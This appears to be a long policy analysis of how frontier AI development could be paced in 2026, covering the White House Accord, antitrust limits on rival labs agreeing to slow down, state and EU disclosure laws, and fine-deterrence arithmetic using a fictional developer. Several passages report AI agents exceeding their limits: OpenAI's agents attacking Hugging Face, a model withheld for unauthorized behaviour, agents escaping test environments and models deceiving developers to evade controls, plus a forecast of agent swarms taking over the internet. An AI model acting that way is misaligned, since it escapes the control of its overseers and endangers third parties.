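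Anthropic's contracts add to the pressure. *The Wall Street Journal*, which thezvi quotes, put its cloud computing commitments at around $450 billion over seven to ten years, most of which it can't cancel. Spread evenly, that is $5 to $7 billion every six weeks, whether or not Anthropic trains anything. It could use much of that capacity to serve customers during a pause, and it had over $130 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June. Anthropic could clearly afford to pause for some months, but it might not be able to afford a pause of several years.

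### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Microsoft's chief executive attended but didn't sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces most of the text. The accord first states that every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely, then sets out four layers of controls.

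1. Each company should have "robust internal controls" to monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and deployment. These should cover cybersecurity, biology and chemical threats, and keep models from hacking other systems. The Accord doesn't define "robust" or propose a way to measure it, an objection that Nautilus' *“Morally Binding” AI Safety Pledge Mocked* reports from the AI governance specialist Luiza Jarovsky.
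2. An internal team should check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems. Its members would be employees, and the Accord doesn't protect them if they object to a launch.
3. An "independent external auditor or evaluator" should assess the same controls. The company can choose and pay this auditor, and the National Law Review notes that the text sets no qualifications, testing methods or duty to publish the results.
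4. An independent committee of the board should receive the reports and see that the company deals with what they reveal. The committee has no instructions for the case that matters most, in which an auditor finds a serious problem just before a release.

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and added that over time "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations." The Accord does not limit the speed of development, so Gan does not expect it to slow the race.

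Sanger (2026), in *Trump's AI safety pact revives Biden-era model*, notes that many of the companies in the new accord made similar promises to President Biden in July 2023. The monitoring the companies then set up did not prevent the break-ins of 2026, nearly all of which they discovered after the fact. Ben Buchanan, who helped write the 2023 pledge, told Sanger that its drafters had known it wouldn't be enough, so Biden followed it with an executive order, which Trump then overrode. Sanger credits the new accord with one advance, outside experts working within the companies, although its published wording calls only for an auditor or evaluator.

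### What an enforceable version would look like

American officials already write promises that companies have to keep. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States reviews foreign purchases of American businesses and can approve them on the condition that the companies sign security agreements. By law, those agreements must be effective, verifiable, and possible to monitor and enforce. Connor Martin, the committee's former deputy director, compares them with the Accord in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*. He says a government lawyer would strike out the Accord's phrase "we believe each company should" because nobody can show that a company has broken it, and he finds the word "will" only in the promise to hold meetings.

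He overlooks a line in which the Accord's signatories state that "each of our companies are committed to doing this", which is much firmer than "should". But the line includes no date or test of compliance. A drafter from Martin's old office might have written that each company shall, by 31 December, hire an auditor approved by the government, give the auditor its training records, and send the report to a named agency within 30 days. The deadline that the White House later set for hiring auditors supplies only the date.

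Better wording alone wouldn't be enough to bind the companies. A foreign buyer signs a security agreement because it wants a deal that the president could otherwise block, and it faces fines if it breaks the terms. In 2024 the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States announced a $60 million penalty against T-Mobile for breaching its agreement by failing to prevent and promptly report unauthorized access to data. The AI companies didn't need permission when they signed the Accord, so the government had nothing to withhold. Martin adds that their commercial incentives haven't changed, and that moving money and staff to safety makes business sense only if it is as profitable as spending them on capability.

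### Whether a broken promise counts as deception

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, is more optimistic about the Accord. It argues that because the companies made their commitments publicly, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could punish those that break them. The FTC can act against deceptive business practices, which generally means statements that are likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that affects their choices. It has used this power against companies that broke their own privacy policies, even though no law had required them to make those promises.

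How well this would work depends on what a company had said. If Halyard, the fictional developer, announced that an independent auditor had approved its controls when no audit had taken place, and customers rely on such claims, this would be ordinary deception and the FTC would have a strong case. If Halyard instead signed the Accord and then never hired an auditor, the FTC could point to the words "committed to doing this", and Halyard would answer that "should" left the timing and method to its discretion. If Halyard announced that it was withdrawing from the Accord because a competitor had caught up, customers would know that the commitment had ended, and the FTC would have little basis for a complaint. Anthropic's open change of policy in February resembles this last case.

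Punishment would also be too slow for a race in which the leaders are a few months apart. The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deception of this kind. It obtains an order against repeating the conduct, and seeks fines if the company breaks the order. Facebook settled charges over its privacy promises in an order that became final in 2012. In 2019, it agreed to pay $5 billion for violating that order.

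The Accord doesn't bind a new developer that never signed it. The Cato Institute suggests that courts might eventually treat the Accord as the standard for the whole industry, but admits that this would take time. It also worries that officials are free to improvise sanctions because nobody has said which ones the government may use. The FTC could plausibly deter companies from lying about their safeguards, but it can't make them keep a promise they are willing to abandon publicly.

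### Delays that nobody ordered

Anthropic was not the only company to slow down in 2026 without a law that required it.

| Step | Known cost | Who could have stopped a reversal |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI pauses training, August | Two weeks | No outsider with a clear power to do so |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra, September | Sales of a finished model | The OpenAI Foundation's safety committee |
| Anthropic delays pretraining, November to January | At least six weeks | Anthropic's board, which the founders can probably outvote |
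| Anthropic's wait before new models help build successors | 14 days for each such model | The same board |

OpenAI's two steps were not entirely voluntary. Its August pause, mentioned in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'* (Kahn, 2026), followed its agents' attack on Hugging Face. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that OpenAI stopped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised safety concerns, and the company had to weigh the model's ability against unauthorized behaviour. A model that exceeds its instructions endangers strangers, but it is also a bad product and could lead to lawsuits, so a company that cared only about profit might have held it back too. Altman's signal that OpenAI would not go ahead with its own share offering amid the safety risks is harder to explain by profit, although companies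 postpone offerings for many reasons.

Anthropic's delay is better evidence of restraint, because Amodei says no incident prompted it. The six-week delay is nearly half of a three-month lead over another American company, or 12% to 23% of the lead he estimates over China. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models, and Amodei wrote of "costly delays", according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

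Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving* reports that the company used the delay to move staff to security work and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Its shares closed up 15.9% on the day of the announcement, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. One day's price is weak evidence, especially for a stock that had fallen below its offering price the week before, but the rise doesn't fit the idea that markets make any slowdown impossible.

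Anthropic's waiting period is much shorter than the one Amodei wants for the whole industry. Reuters attributes the difference to pressure to keep up. This roughly fits the collective action argument, under which a company will accept a short delay alone but ask for a long one only if everybody has to wait. Anthropic may lengthen the period, and Amodei says he will extend the pretraining delay if he isn't satisfied by January.

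In October Anthropic agreed to let the nonprofit METR assess its models and safety practices. METR could perhaps tell the public if Anthropic cut either delay short, but it couldn't make the company wait. The trust could object through the directors it elects, and the founders control more than half of the ordinary votes.

A company that sincerely wanted to be bound by law could ask Congress to bind it. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, agrees with much of Amodei's November essay but doubts that Anthropic will act on it. According to Common Dreams (2026), he notes that the only federal bill the company had supported was an industry draft from October, which would have overridden some state AI laws and let the government block dangerous models only when they posed an imminent threat of catastrophe. Amodei has promised to make stronger legislation one of his top priorities.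 Bullock suggests writing the bill that the essay describes and seeing whether Anthropic supports it.

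## Agreements between rival companies and antitrust law

A developer that waits two weeks on its own might wait three months if its competitors first promised to do the same. In his 12 September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei asked for a lawful way for developers to exchange such promises.

In 2023 he thought a pause made little sense, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling stronger ones. He changed his mind because AI was speeding up the development of its successors, and because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm of agents could take over the whole internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) objects that he doesn't explain how he arrived at this forecast. The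 objection is fair, but other companies could want an agreement without accepting his timeline.

Amodei's plan has three steps. First, each developer would give outside evaluators the same access as employees, which Anthropic promised to do regardless of what the others did. Second, developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Third, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Amodei admitted that some agreements between developers would be "legally challenging". According to Holland & Knight, an American law firm, he suggests "government mediation or waivers of antitrust restrictions" in a footnote. The companies might limit the computing power they use for training, or their use of AI to improve AI. They might also agree on checkpoints, so that a model able to break into software at a certain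 rate would have to pass more tests before anyone developed it further.

*4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) reports that Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis endorsed "variations" of the proposal. Altman agreed on the need for pacing and matched the promise about evaluators. Musk wrote only "Dario is right." Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that neither reply endorsed the whole plan.

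### What a contract would add

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a race in which no company can slow down alone without falling behind. To slow down, companies in Fudenberg and Koh's model need either reassurance that the others will too or a penalty for racing, depending on how great the danger is.

A contract could help in either case. Suppose Halyard, the fictional developer, and a competitor each announce that they will "slow down". Halyard stops training but keeps improving its data, while the competitor finishes a training run it had already started. Each could believe that the other cheated. A contract could define a frontier model, specify when the wait begins, name someone to check compliance, and set a penalty.

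### What the Sherman Act forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, outlaws contracts and conspiracies "in restraint of trade". Courts read this as a ban on unreasonable restraints. When competitors agree to fix prices, divide up a market or restrict output, courts usually condemn the agreement *per se*, meaning without examining its actual effects. They judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

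An agreement to slow down looks like a restriction of output, because customers get new models later. Holland & Knight thinks a safety justification is unlikely to save the agreement if a court decides that the agreement's sole purpose is to restrict production. Companies would face much less antitrust risk if they paid for safety research together and each set its own timetable.

A company that slows down alone, as Anthropic did, doesn't violate section 1, because the offence requires an agreement. But courts can infer an agreement from what companies say and do. If Halyard announced that it would wait 60 days provided its competitors did the same, and they all then waited exactly 60 days, a plaintiff would call this an offer and an acceptance. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, thinks even OpenAI's charter promise to stop competing with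 a careful rival and start assisting it could be treated as an agreement, since the rival would presumably have to accept the help.

The most awkward precedent for Amodei is *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society's code of ethics barred engineers from discussing prices with a client until the client had chosen an engineer. The society argued that price competition would lead to cheap and dangerous work. The Supreme Court held that courts applying the rule of reason consider how an agreement affects competition and cannot accept the argument that competition itself is harmful. It added that exceptions for dangerous goods and services "would be tantamount to a repeal of the statute", since defective cars, drugs and aircraft parts can all hurt people. An industry that thinks competition is bad for the public can ask Congress for an exemption.

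Amodei's warning about a race to the bottom is close to the engineers' argument. Even if developers persuaded a court to apply the rule of reason, they would still have to show that slowing down helped competition. They could argue that customers want reliable models and that no company can develop good tests alone. That is a good defence of joint testing, but it doesn't justify a joint delay well, because a company that thinks customers prefer careful development can offer it on its own.

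Felstead mentions a possible way around the *per se* rule. In a 1984 case about televised college football, the Supreme Court applied the rule of reason because teams can't play each other without agreeing on some rules. The colleges lost anyway. The analogy with AI is also weak, because developers already sell competing models without any agreement about speed.

The penalties give lawyers good reason to be cautious. Customers and competitors who prove a violation can recover three times their losses, and state attorneys general can sue too. The Justice Department can prosecute the worst cases, and convicted executives face up to ten years in prison.

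### Warnings, tests and speed

Companies can share warnings with fairly little antitrust risk. If Halyard discovers that its agents can escape from a widely used testing environment, it can tell competitors how to close the gap without mentioning prices or launch dates. In 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC said that properly designed sharing of technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. Congress added an antitrust exemption for such sharing the next year.

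Shared tests are usually lawful as well. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models. But established companies may design a standard to keep competitors out. In the 1980s, makers of steel tubing for electrical wires packed a fire-safety association's meeting with people recruited to vote against plastic tubing. The Supreme Court held in 1988 that the manufacturers could be liable under antitrust law. Large AI developers could exclude competitors more subtly by agreeing on a test that a small company couldn't afford.

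A test becomes a speed limit if failing it means that everyone must stop. Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, propose that when one developer's model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, the others also pause work on similar models until they have adequate precautions. Felstead assesses four ways to arrange this:

| Arrangement | Antitrust risk, according to Felstead |
|---|---|
| Each developer decides for itself, under public pressure | Low, if there is no hidden agreement |
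| Developers sign a contract with each other | Considerable, with a risk of *per se* condemnation |
| Each developer signs separately with the same auditor | Still a risk, because one developer's failure stops another's work, but independent and objective tests would help the defence |
| A law requires the pause | None from complying with the law |

Competitors who agree on a pace can also misuse the agreement to slow down safety improvements. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the large American carmakers, alleging that they had used a joint programme on air pollution to delay pollution controls. The carmakers settled without admitting the allegation.

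### What existing statutes protect

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act protects some joint research by requiring courts to judge it under the rule of reason. Companies that notify the government of their research can also limit any damages to the actual loss, instead of three times that amount.

Joint work on safety tests would probably qualify, but a joint delay probably wouldn't. The act excludes agreements that restrict how members market or provide their products, and most agreements that restrict a member's other research. Felstead suggests an exception for pauses that are temporary, open to review and tied to a specific danger. He also discusses a draft bill from the Law Reform Institute that would exempt companies that exchange "information or assistance" to reduce risks from frontier models. He thinks the bill has considerable merit, but a promise to stop training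 is not clearly information or assistance.

Another route might be the Defense Production Act, which lets the government sponsor voluntary agreements between companies to meet threats to national defence. Participants get a defence against antitrust claims if the attorney general finds that a less anticompetitive arrangement wouldn't work. The government used the act in 2020 to coordinate medical supplies during the pandemic, but using it to slow an industry down would be hard to justify.

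Informal encouragement from the White House would not protect companies from antitrust liability. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil Co.* (1940), oil companies pointed out that federal officials had known about their scheme to raise prices. The Supreme Court said that officials' approval could not give the companies immunity without authority from Congress. The same would apply if the signatories of the White House Accord used their regular meetings to agree on how fast to develop AI.

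### The European rule

An American waiver would not protect the companies in Europe. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union covers agreements that foreign companies carry out in the EU, and it mentions agreements to limit "technical development". It exempts an agreement that promotes technical or economic progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts no more than necessary and leaves substantial competition.

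In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million under this rule. They and Daimler, which escaped a fine by reporting the cartel, had agreed not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond the legal minimum. The Commission did not accuse them of fixing prices. It told them which parts of their cooperation were acceptable, such as a common design for the pipe used to refill the cleaning fluid.

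The competition lawyer Huijts makes a similar distinction for AI. He thinks carefully structured talks about common safety standards may be possible if they don't make it harder for new companies to enter the market or grow. An agreement on speed would be harder to defend, because it deliberately limits technical development. The developers could argue that the delay prevents a catastrophe, but they would still have to show that it promotes progress.

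### Whether developers need an exemption

FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said that "regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging" (quoted in Mondaq), though CNA reports that he was giving his personal opinion. Regulation would make it harder for new companies to enter, and the exemption would let established ones stop competing with each other. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request for an exemption "a ruse". Some smaller technology companies have also questioned whether an exemption would strengthen the largest developers, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*.

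Smaller companies have good reason to fear expensive audits, since a large developer can spread the cost over far more customers. But if only the leaders slowed down, smaller competitors would get a chance to catch up, although customers would wait longer for better models. The objection about moats is therefore stronger against compulsory tests and audits than against a slowdown that binds only the leaders.

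Two former officials think existing law is enough. Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC, says existing law already covers dangerous products. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Justice Department's antitrust division, says genuine cooperation on safety needs no exemption because antitrust law doesn't prohibit it. The division's current head, Stanley Woodward, said any frontier developer with a concern "would get a meeting". In September 2026 the Justice Department was considering new guidance on AI safety.

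David Sacks, a technology adviser to President Trump, told Amodei and Altman in a post to slow down if they were worried and to stop pretending that they needed antitrust law suspended. He called their companies a duopoly and wrote that the easiest way to avoid building superintelligence was "for you to agree not to build it" (reproduced in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff*, 2026). Section 1 of the Sherman Act is meant to prohibit agreements between dominant companies not to build a product.

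The case for an exemption rests on legal certainty. Felstead argues that companies may avoid even lawful cooperation if their lawyers can't predict how a court would rule. The Justice Department and the FTC made rulings harder to predict in December 2024 by withdrawing their guidelines on cooperation between competitors. The Justice Department can review a proposed arrangement and say whether it currently intends to challenge it, but its answer doesn't stop private plaintiffs from suing or bind the next administration.

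Khan, Kanter and Woodward are convincing about warnings and most joint tests, for which clear guidance would probably be enough. They don't solve the problem of agreements to limit speed, because guidance cannot legalize an agreement that the statute forbids. Only Congress can solve it, by exempting such agreements or imposing the limit itself. In November, Amodei proposed legislation that included speed limits, which would make a private agreement less necessary.

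### Whether a lawful agreement would hold

Suppose Congress grants a waiver, and four developers sign a contract to wait 60 days before using a new model to build its successor. Someone has to check that they do. Evaluators inside each company could do this, but thezvi thinks developers have not given evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets. Weapons inspectors have run into the same problem. An evaluator who worked at all four companies might also pass secrets between them, so it would be safer for evaluators to report only whether each company had waited the 60 days.

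The other companies would also have to trust the evaluator. Sacks says METR is "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff", and The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* reports that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to evaluate it. A competitor would reasonably prefer an evaluator that all four companies had chosen and paid for together, though neither point shows that the evaluators are biased. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, replies that bank supervisors have an effect only because the government can impose serious penalties.

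Without a waiver, the other developers would have almost no legal remedy against one that broke the agreement. American courts generally refuse to enforce a promise that is itself an illegal restraint of trade, and Article 101 makes such agreements void. Halyard could sign the contract, break it and defend itself by arguing that the contract was illegal.

With a waiver, the other companies could sue for damages, but they would struggle to prove how much Halyard's one-month head start had cost them. The companies could agree on damages in advance, though courts usually reject a sum far larger than the expected harm. Gan's figures suggest that deterring a large developer would take billions of dollars a month. An order to stop training would be more useful, if a judge or an arbitrator could issue it within days. Otherwise the other companies could only abandon the limit and race.

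Companies that hadn't signed could ignore the contract. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), which opposes Amodei's plan, puts Meta's open models about four months behind the best closed ones. If Meta didn't sign, a wait of 60 to 90 days could shrink the signers' lead by half to three quarters. Jointly asking chip makers to stop supplying Meta could also violate antitrust law, unless the waiver covered it.

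Ordinary cartels have this difficulty too. Levenstein and Suslow (2006), in *What Determines Cartel Success?*, reviewed studies of many cartels and found that some lasted for a decade or more while others collapsed quickly. Cheating ended some of them, but bigger problems were new competitors entering the market and the need to adjust the agreement as conditions changed. AI has both problems, since new developers keep appearing and a limit on computing power can become outdated when someone finds a more efficient way to train models. Amodei himself thinks regulating every American frontier developer would work best, because it would cover "even those who are unwilling to cooperate voluntarily".

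## Disclosure laws, audits and fines

Some laws already apply to AI developers. The European Union's rules for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, and California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. New York and Illinois have passed similar acts that take effect later. All four mainly require developers to describe and report risks. Unlike some bills in Congress, none requires developers to get permission to train a model.

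### What the laws require

California's statute, which GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025) reproduces, covers anyone who trains a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Most of the duties fall on "large" developers, those that also had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. A large developer must publish and follow a framework describing how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. The developer must also publish a summary of its risk assessments whenever it releases a frontier model.

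SB 53 requires developers to comply with their own frameworks, which makes their promises legally binding in a way that Anthropic's scaling policy never was. But a developer can change its framework at any time, provided it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. SB 53 was already in force when Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, and nothing in the statute would have prevented that change.

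New York's RAISE Act imposes most of the same duties. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The version legislators passed in 2025 would have banned releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final version has no such ban. It also cut the maximum penalties by nine tenths, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains. A first violation can now cost a developer at most $1 million instead of $10 million, and each later one $3 million instead of $30 million.

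Under the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), no large developer may "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement. The statement only has to identify the company, its offices, its main owners and some people to contact. Unlike a licensing authority, the office that receives it has no power to reject it because a model is dangerous. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day. The office can also write new reporting rules, which may matter more than the statement itself.

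The Illinois General Assembly's engrossed bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, adds a yearly audit from 2028. It bars auditors with a financial interest in the developer and forbids payment that depends on the audit's result. Auditors can see unredacted documents, and the developer must publish their report, with redactions, within 30 days. These terms are much stricter than the White House Accord's, although the developer still chooses and pays the auditor.

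According to the Daily Herald, OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the Illinois bill, which passed the state's House unanimously. The companies probably didn't expect the law to cost them much. Their support doesn't prove that the law is ineffective, however, because a developer may welcome a duty that also falls on its rivals.

The EU's AI Act applies to companies that offer general-purpose models in Europe, wherever they are based. Its strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", and it presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses such risk. Providers of these models must assess and reduce those risks and notify the European Commission once they know they are developing such a model. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, test models and order corrective measures, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). The Next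 Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* reports that the Commission can also restrict a model's access to the European market.

| | California | New York | Illinois | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | Registration 2027, audits 2028 | Duties August 2025, enforcement August 2026 |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | "Without undue delay" |
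| Enforcer | Attorney general | Attorney general, and a financial services office for registration | Attorney general, and the emergency management agency for registration | The Commission's AI Office |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | €15 million or 3% of worldwide yearly turnover, whichever is higher |
| Ban on a dangerous training run | None | None for registered developers | None for registered developers | None |

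### When a fine deters

In the standard economic model of punishment, which Gary Becker set out in 1968, a company breaks a rule if it expects to profit from doing so. If G is the gain, F is the fine and p is the probability of having to pay it, the fine deters the company only if pF is greater than G.

Suppose Halyard, the fictional developer, sells $36.5 billion a year, or $100 million a day. The maximum European fine, 3% of turnover, would be about $1.1 billion, or 11 days of sales. Suppose also that a rule delays a new model that would raise Halyard's sales by 30%, and that half of the extra revenue is profit. Halyard then gains $15 million for every day it releases the model early, or $630 million for six weeks. The maximum fine deters a release six weeks early if the chance of paying it is above 58%. For a 60-day wait, the chance would have to be above 82%.

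These probabilities are high but plausible, since it is hard to hide a product that is on sale. But the calculation assumes that Halyard's advantage ends when the waiting period would have ended. If its early customers stay and add 5% to its yearly sales for three years, Halyard gains about $2.7 billion in profit, and even a fine it was sure to receive would be too small to deter it. Gan's estimate also suggests that a 3% fine is too small. It puts the fine needed to deter a company worth $1 trillion at $27 billion for every month gained, which a 3% fine would reach only if the company's yearly turnover were at least $900 billion.

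The European fine is also a percentage of the previous year's turnover, which favours fast-growing companies. If Halyard's sales have tripled since then, the maximum fine is less than four days of current sales. The fine would be more serious for Google, because most of its turnover comes from advertising.

A restriction on sales could be a stronger threat than a fine. If a fifth of Halyard's sales are European and half of that revenue is profit, losing the European market would cost it $10 million a day. The total loss would exceed the maximum fine after about 110 days and keep growing until Halyard complied.

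The American fines are far smaller. A fine of $1 million equals about 14 minutes of Halyard's sales and cancels the gain from releasing the model 96 minutes early. Even the $30 million fine in New York's original act would cancel only the gain from releasing it two days early. A prosecutor could charge many violations at once, but cancelling the gain from a release six weeks early would take 630 violations in California, or 211 in New York or Illinois.

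Still, the caps make more sense for the states' current rules. Filing a report doesn't delay a model's release. If a report costs Halyard $200,000 in staff time, a $1 million fine is enough to deter the company from skipping it when the chance of being fined is above 20%. The caps are too low when obeying would cost the company much more, for example when its own framework forbids a profitable release, or when it would have to report an embarrassing incident a week before selling shares. If legislators added a waiting period to one of these acts without raising the caps, breaking the rule would clearly be more profitable than obeying it.

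### Models that stay inside the company

SB 53 defines deploying a model as making it available to a third party, so a developer that keeps a model for its own researchers doesn't have to publish a transparency report about it. The developer's framework must still cover internal use, and the developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risks from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses. The summaries are confidential, and the office has no power under the statute to stop the work if a summary is alarming.

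Huijts thinks the EU's AI Act generally does not cover internal research models or testing before release. If he is right, the duty to notify the Commission during development is useful mainly for models that a company plans to sell in Europe.

It is doubtful whether California's statute required OpenAI to report the attack on Hugging Face, the incident that did most to change the industry's mind about pacing. A developer must report a "critical safety incident", but theft of a model or loss of control over one counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, but the attack did far less than $1 billion of damage. The remaining clause covers models that deceive their developer to get around its controls, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. It does not apply to an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour. OpenAI could have argued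 that its agents were taking a hacking test, and a prosecutor could have answered that nobody designed the test to make them escape.

Confidential reports also do little to support the kind of agreement that Fudenberg and Koh describe, in which each company slows down because it can see that the others have. Competitors can learn about a model from its transparency report only when the developer releases the model, and by then they could try it themselves.

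### Thresholds and proxies

A legislature can't measure danger directly, so it regulates something easier to measure, which companies can then change without reducing the danger. In October 2022 the United States restricted sales to China of powerful chips that exchanged data above a certain speed. Nvidia began selling versions in China with the speed reduced to below the limit, and officials took a year to change the rule.

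The 10^26 threshold has the same weakness. California's drafters closed one loophole by counting the computing power used for later fine-tuning as well as the original training. They did not count the computing power used to run a model, although a smaller model can often solve harder problems if it has longer to work on them. The framework rules don't cover a model below the threshold, even when a large developer makes it. The state's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions every year from 2027 but can't make the changes itself.

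A dangerous company could fall below the revenue threshold. Safe Superintelligence, which OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024, raised billions of dollars before it had a product to sell. A developer with little revenue that trains a frontier model must still report incidents and may not mislead the public about catastrophic risk. But the penalty clause in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* applies only to large developers, as do the penalty clauses in New York and Illinois.

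The Illinois audit relies on a proxy too, because the auditor mainly checks whether the developer has followed the act and its own framework. Suppose Halyard's framework promises that senior managers will "consider" the results of safety tests before each release. The managers meet, look at terrible results and release the model anyway. An auditor could truthfully report that Halyard had substantially complied. The audit report must also assess the company's internal controls, so a good auditor might criticize the meeting, but the act doesn't require Halyard to change anything in response.

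### Regulating the company instead of the model

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that a law on frontier AI should cover large developers as organisations. They suggest applying it to any company that spends more than a certain amount each year on AI research and development, or on computing power.

Part of their argument is that a model's training no longer determines how dangerous it is. Developers combine several models with other software, and a system's abilities depend on that software and on the computing power used to run it. Thresholds also go out of date. As computing gets cheaper, companies far behind the frontier can cross a fixed limit, and even a regulator that could adjust it would struggle to keep up. Some dangerous activities also don't involve any particular model. A developer might be careless with secret training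 methods, or fail to notice an employee sabotaging its safety systems.

Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that American regulators already supervise banks and insurers as companies, partly because risky financial products change quickly. They estimate that only five to ten American firms develop frontier AI, so a regulator could get to know each of them. They think the regulator's main task for now is to help officials and the public understand risks that experts still disagree about. They don't rule out some requirements for particular models.

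This approach deals well with the gaps in the state laws. A spending threshold would cover a rich laboratory with no customers, and supervision of the whole company would include models that it never releases. Spending is also harder to disguise than the size of one training run, although a company could try to divide it among affiliates. California and New York partly adopt this approach by using revenue thresholds, but their acts apply only to companies that train a model using more than 10^26 operations.

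A spending threshold could miss a cheap but dangerous model. The Chinese developer DeepSeek said in 2024 that the final training run of its V3 model had cost less than $6 million, a figure that left out earlier research. The approach also determines only who the rules cover. Ball and Ramakrishnan deliberately leave open how strict the rules should be, so a legislature could adopt their proposal and require only a yearly report.

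### Enforcement so far

Outsiders can't yet judge how well California's statute is working. The state's first summaries of incident reports and employees' complaints, both anonymous, are due from January 2027. New York's act takes effect the same month, and the first Illinois audits are more than a year away.

The European Commission began earlier but without penalties. From August 2025 its AI Office received information from developers and held "technical compliance dialogues" with them. Most of the relevant developers had signed a voluntary code of practice on how to meet their duties. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI among the signatories.

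Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to make formal requests for information and fine companies for refusing them. In *AI giants get compliance warning as key EU AI Act enforcement starts*, Borak (2026) reported that officials were expected to begin with problems common to all developers, such as safety and security. The AI Office has also opened a secure channel for whistleblowers, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. These preparations are sensible, but we can infer little from them about what the Commission would do if a leading developer refused to hand over its records.

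The Commission's record with a related law, the Digital Services Act, suggests that penalties could be slow. It opened formal proceedings against the social network X in December 2023 and fined the company €120 million two years later for breaking transparency rules. Penalties that take this long come too late to bind developers who are only months apart.

### Whether disclosure works indirectly

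Supporters of disclosure laws can reply that the fine is only part of what a developer loses through misconduct. Once the facts are public, customers may leave, employees may resign and victims may sue. If L is the total of these other losses, the condition for deterrence becomes p(F + L) > G. When Halyard has an even chance of exposure and stands to gain $630 million, L has to be about $1.26 billion in California, or 3.4% of yearly sales. Losing a few large customers could cost that much. If the gain is $2.7 billion, L has to be about 15% of yearly sales, which is a lot to expect from bad publicity.

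Employees are probably the most important source of this pressure, because they know what is happening before a release. SB 53 forbids developers to punish safety staff who report a catastrophic danger or a violation to the authorities. If an employee sues and shows that the report contributed to the punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the report. Wilson Sonsini notes that these employees can bring their own cases, whereas only the attorney general can seek the civil penalties. SB 53's protection covers people responsible for managing the risk of critical incidents, so an engineer on another team must rely on California's general whistleblower law. New York's act has no whistleblower protection of its own.

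Investors are a less reliable source of pressure on developers. They may sell if a report reveals a danger that could ruin the company, but they might also learn from the same report that its new model is unusually capable. At a founder-controlled company such as Anthropic, other investors can't force a change of course whatever they learn.

Insurers could charge careless developers more, and independent audits would help them set the price. But in 2025 several insurers asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI from ordinary business policies, and higher premiums don't affect a developer without insurance. The largest developers can pay for moderate accidents themselves, and no insurer could pay for a global catastrophe.

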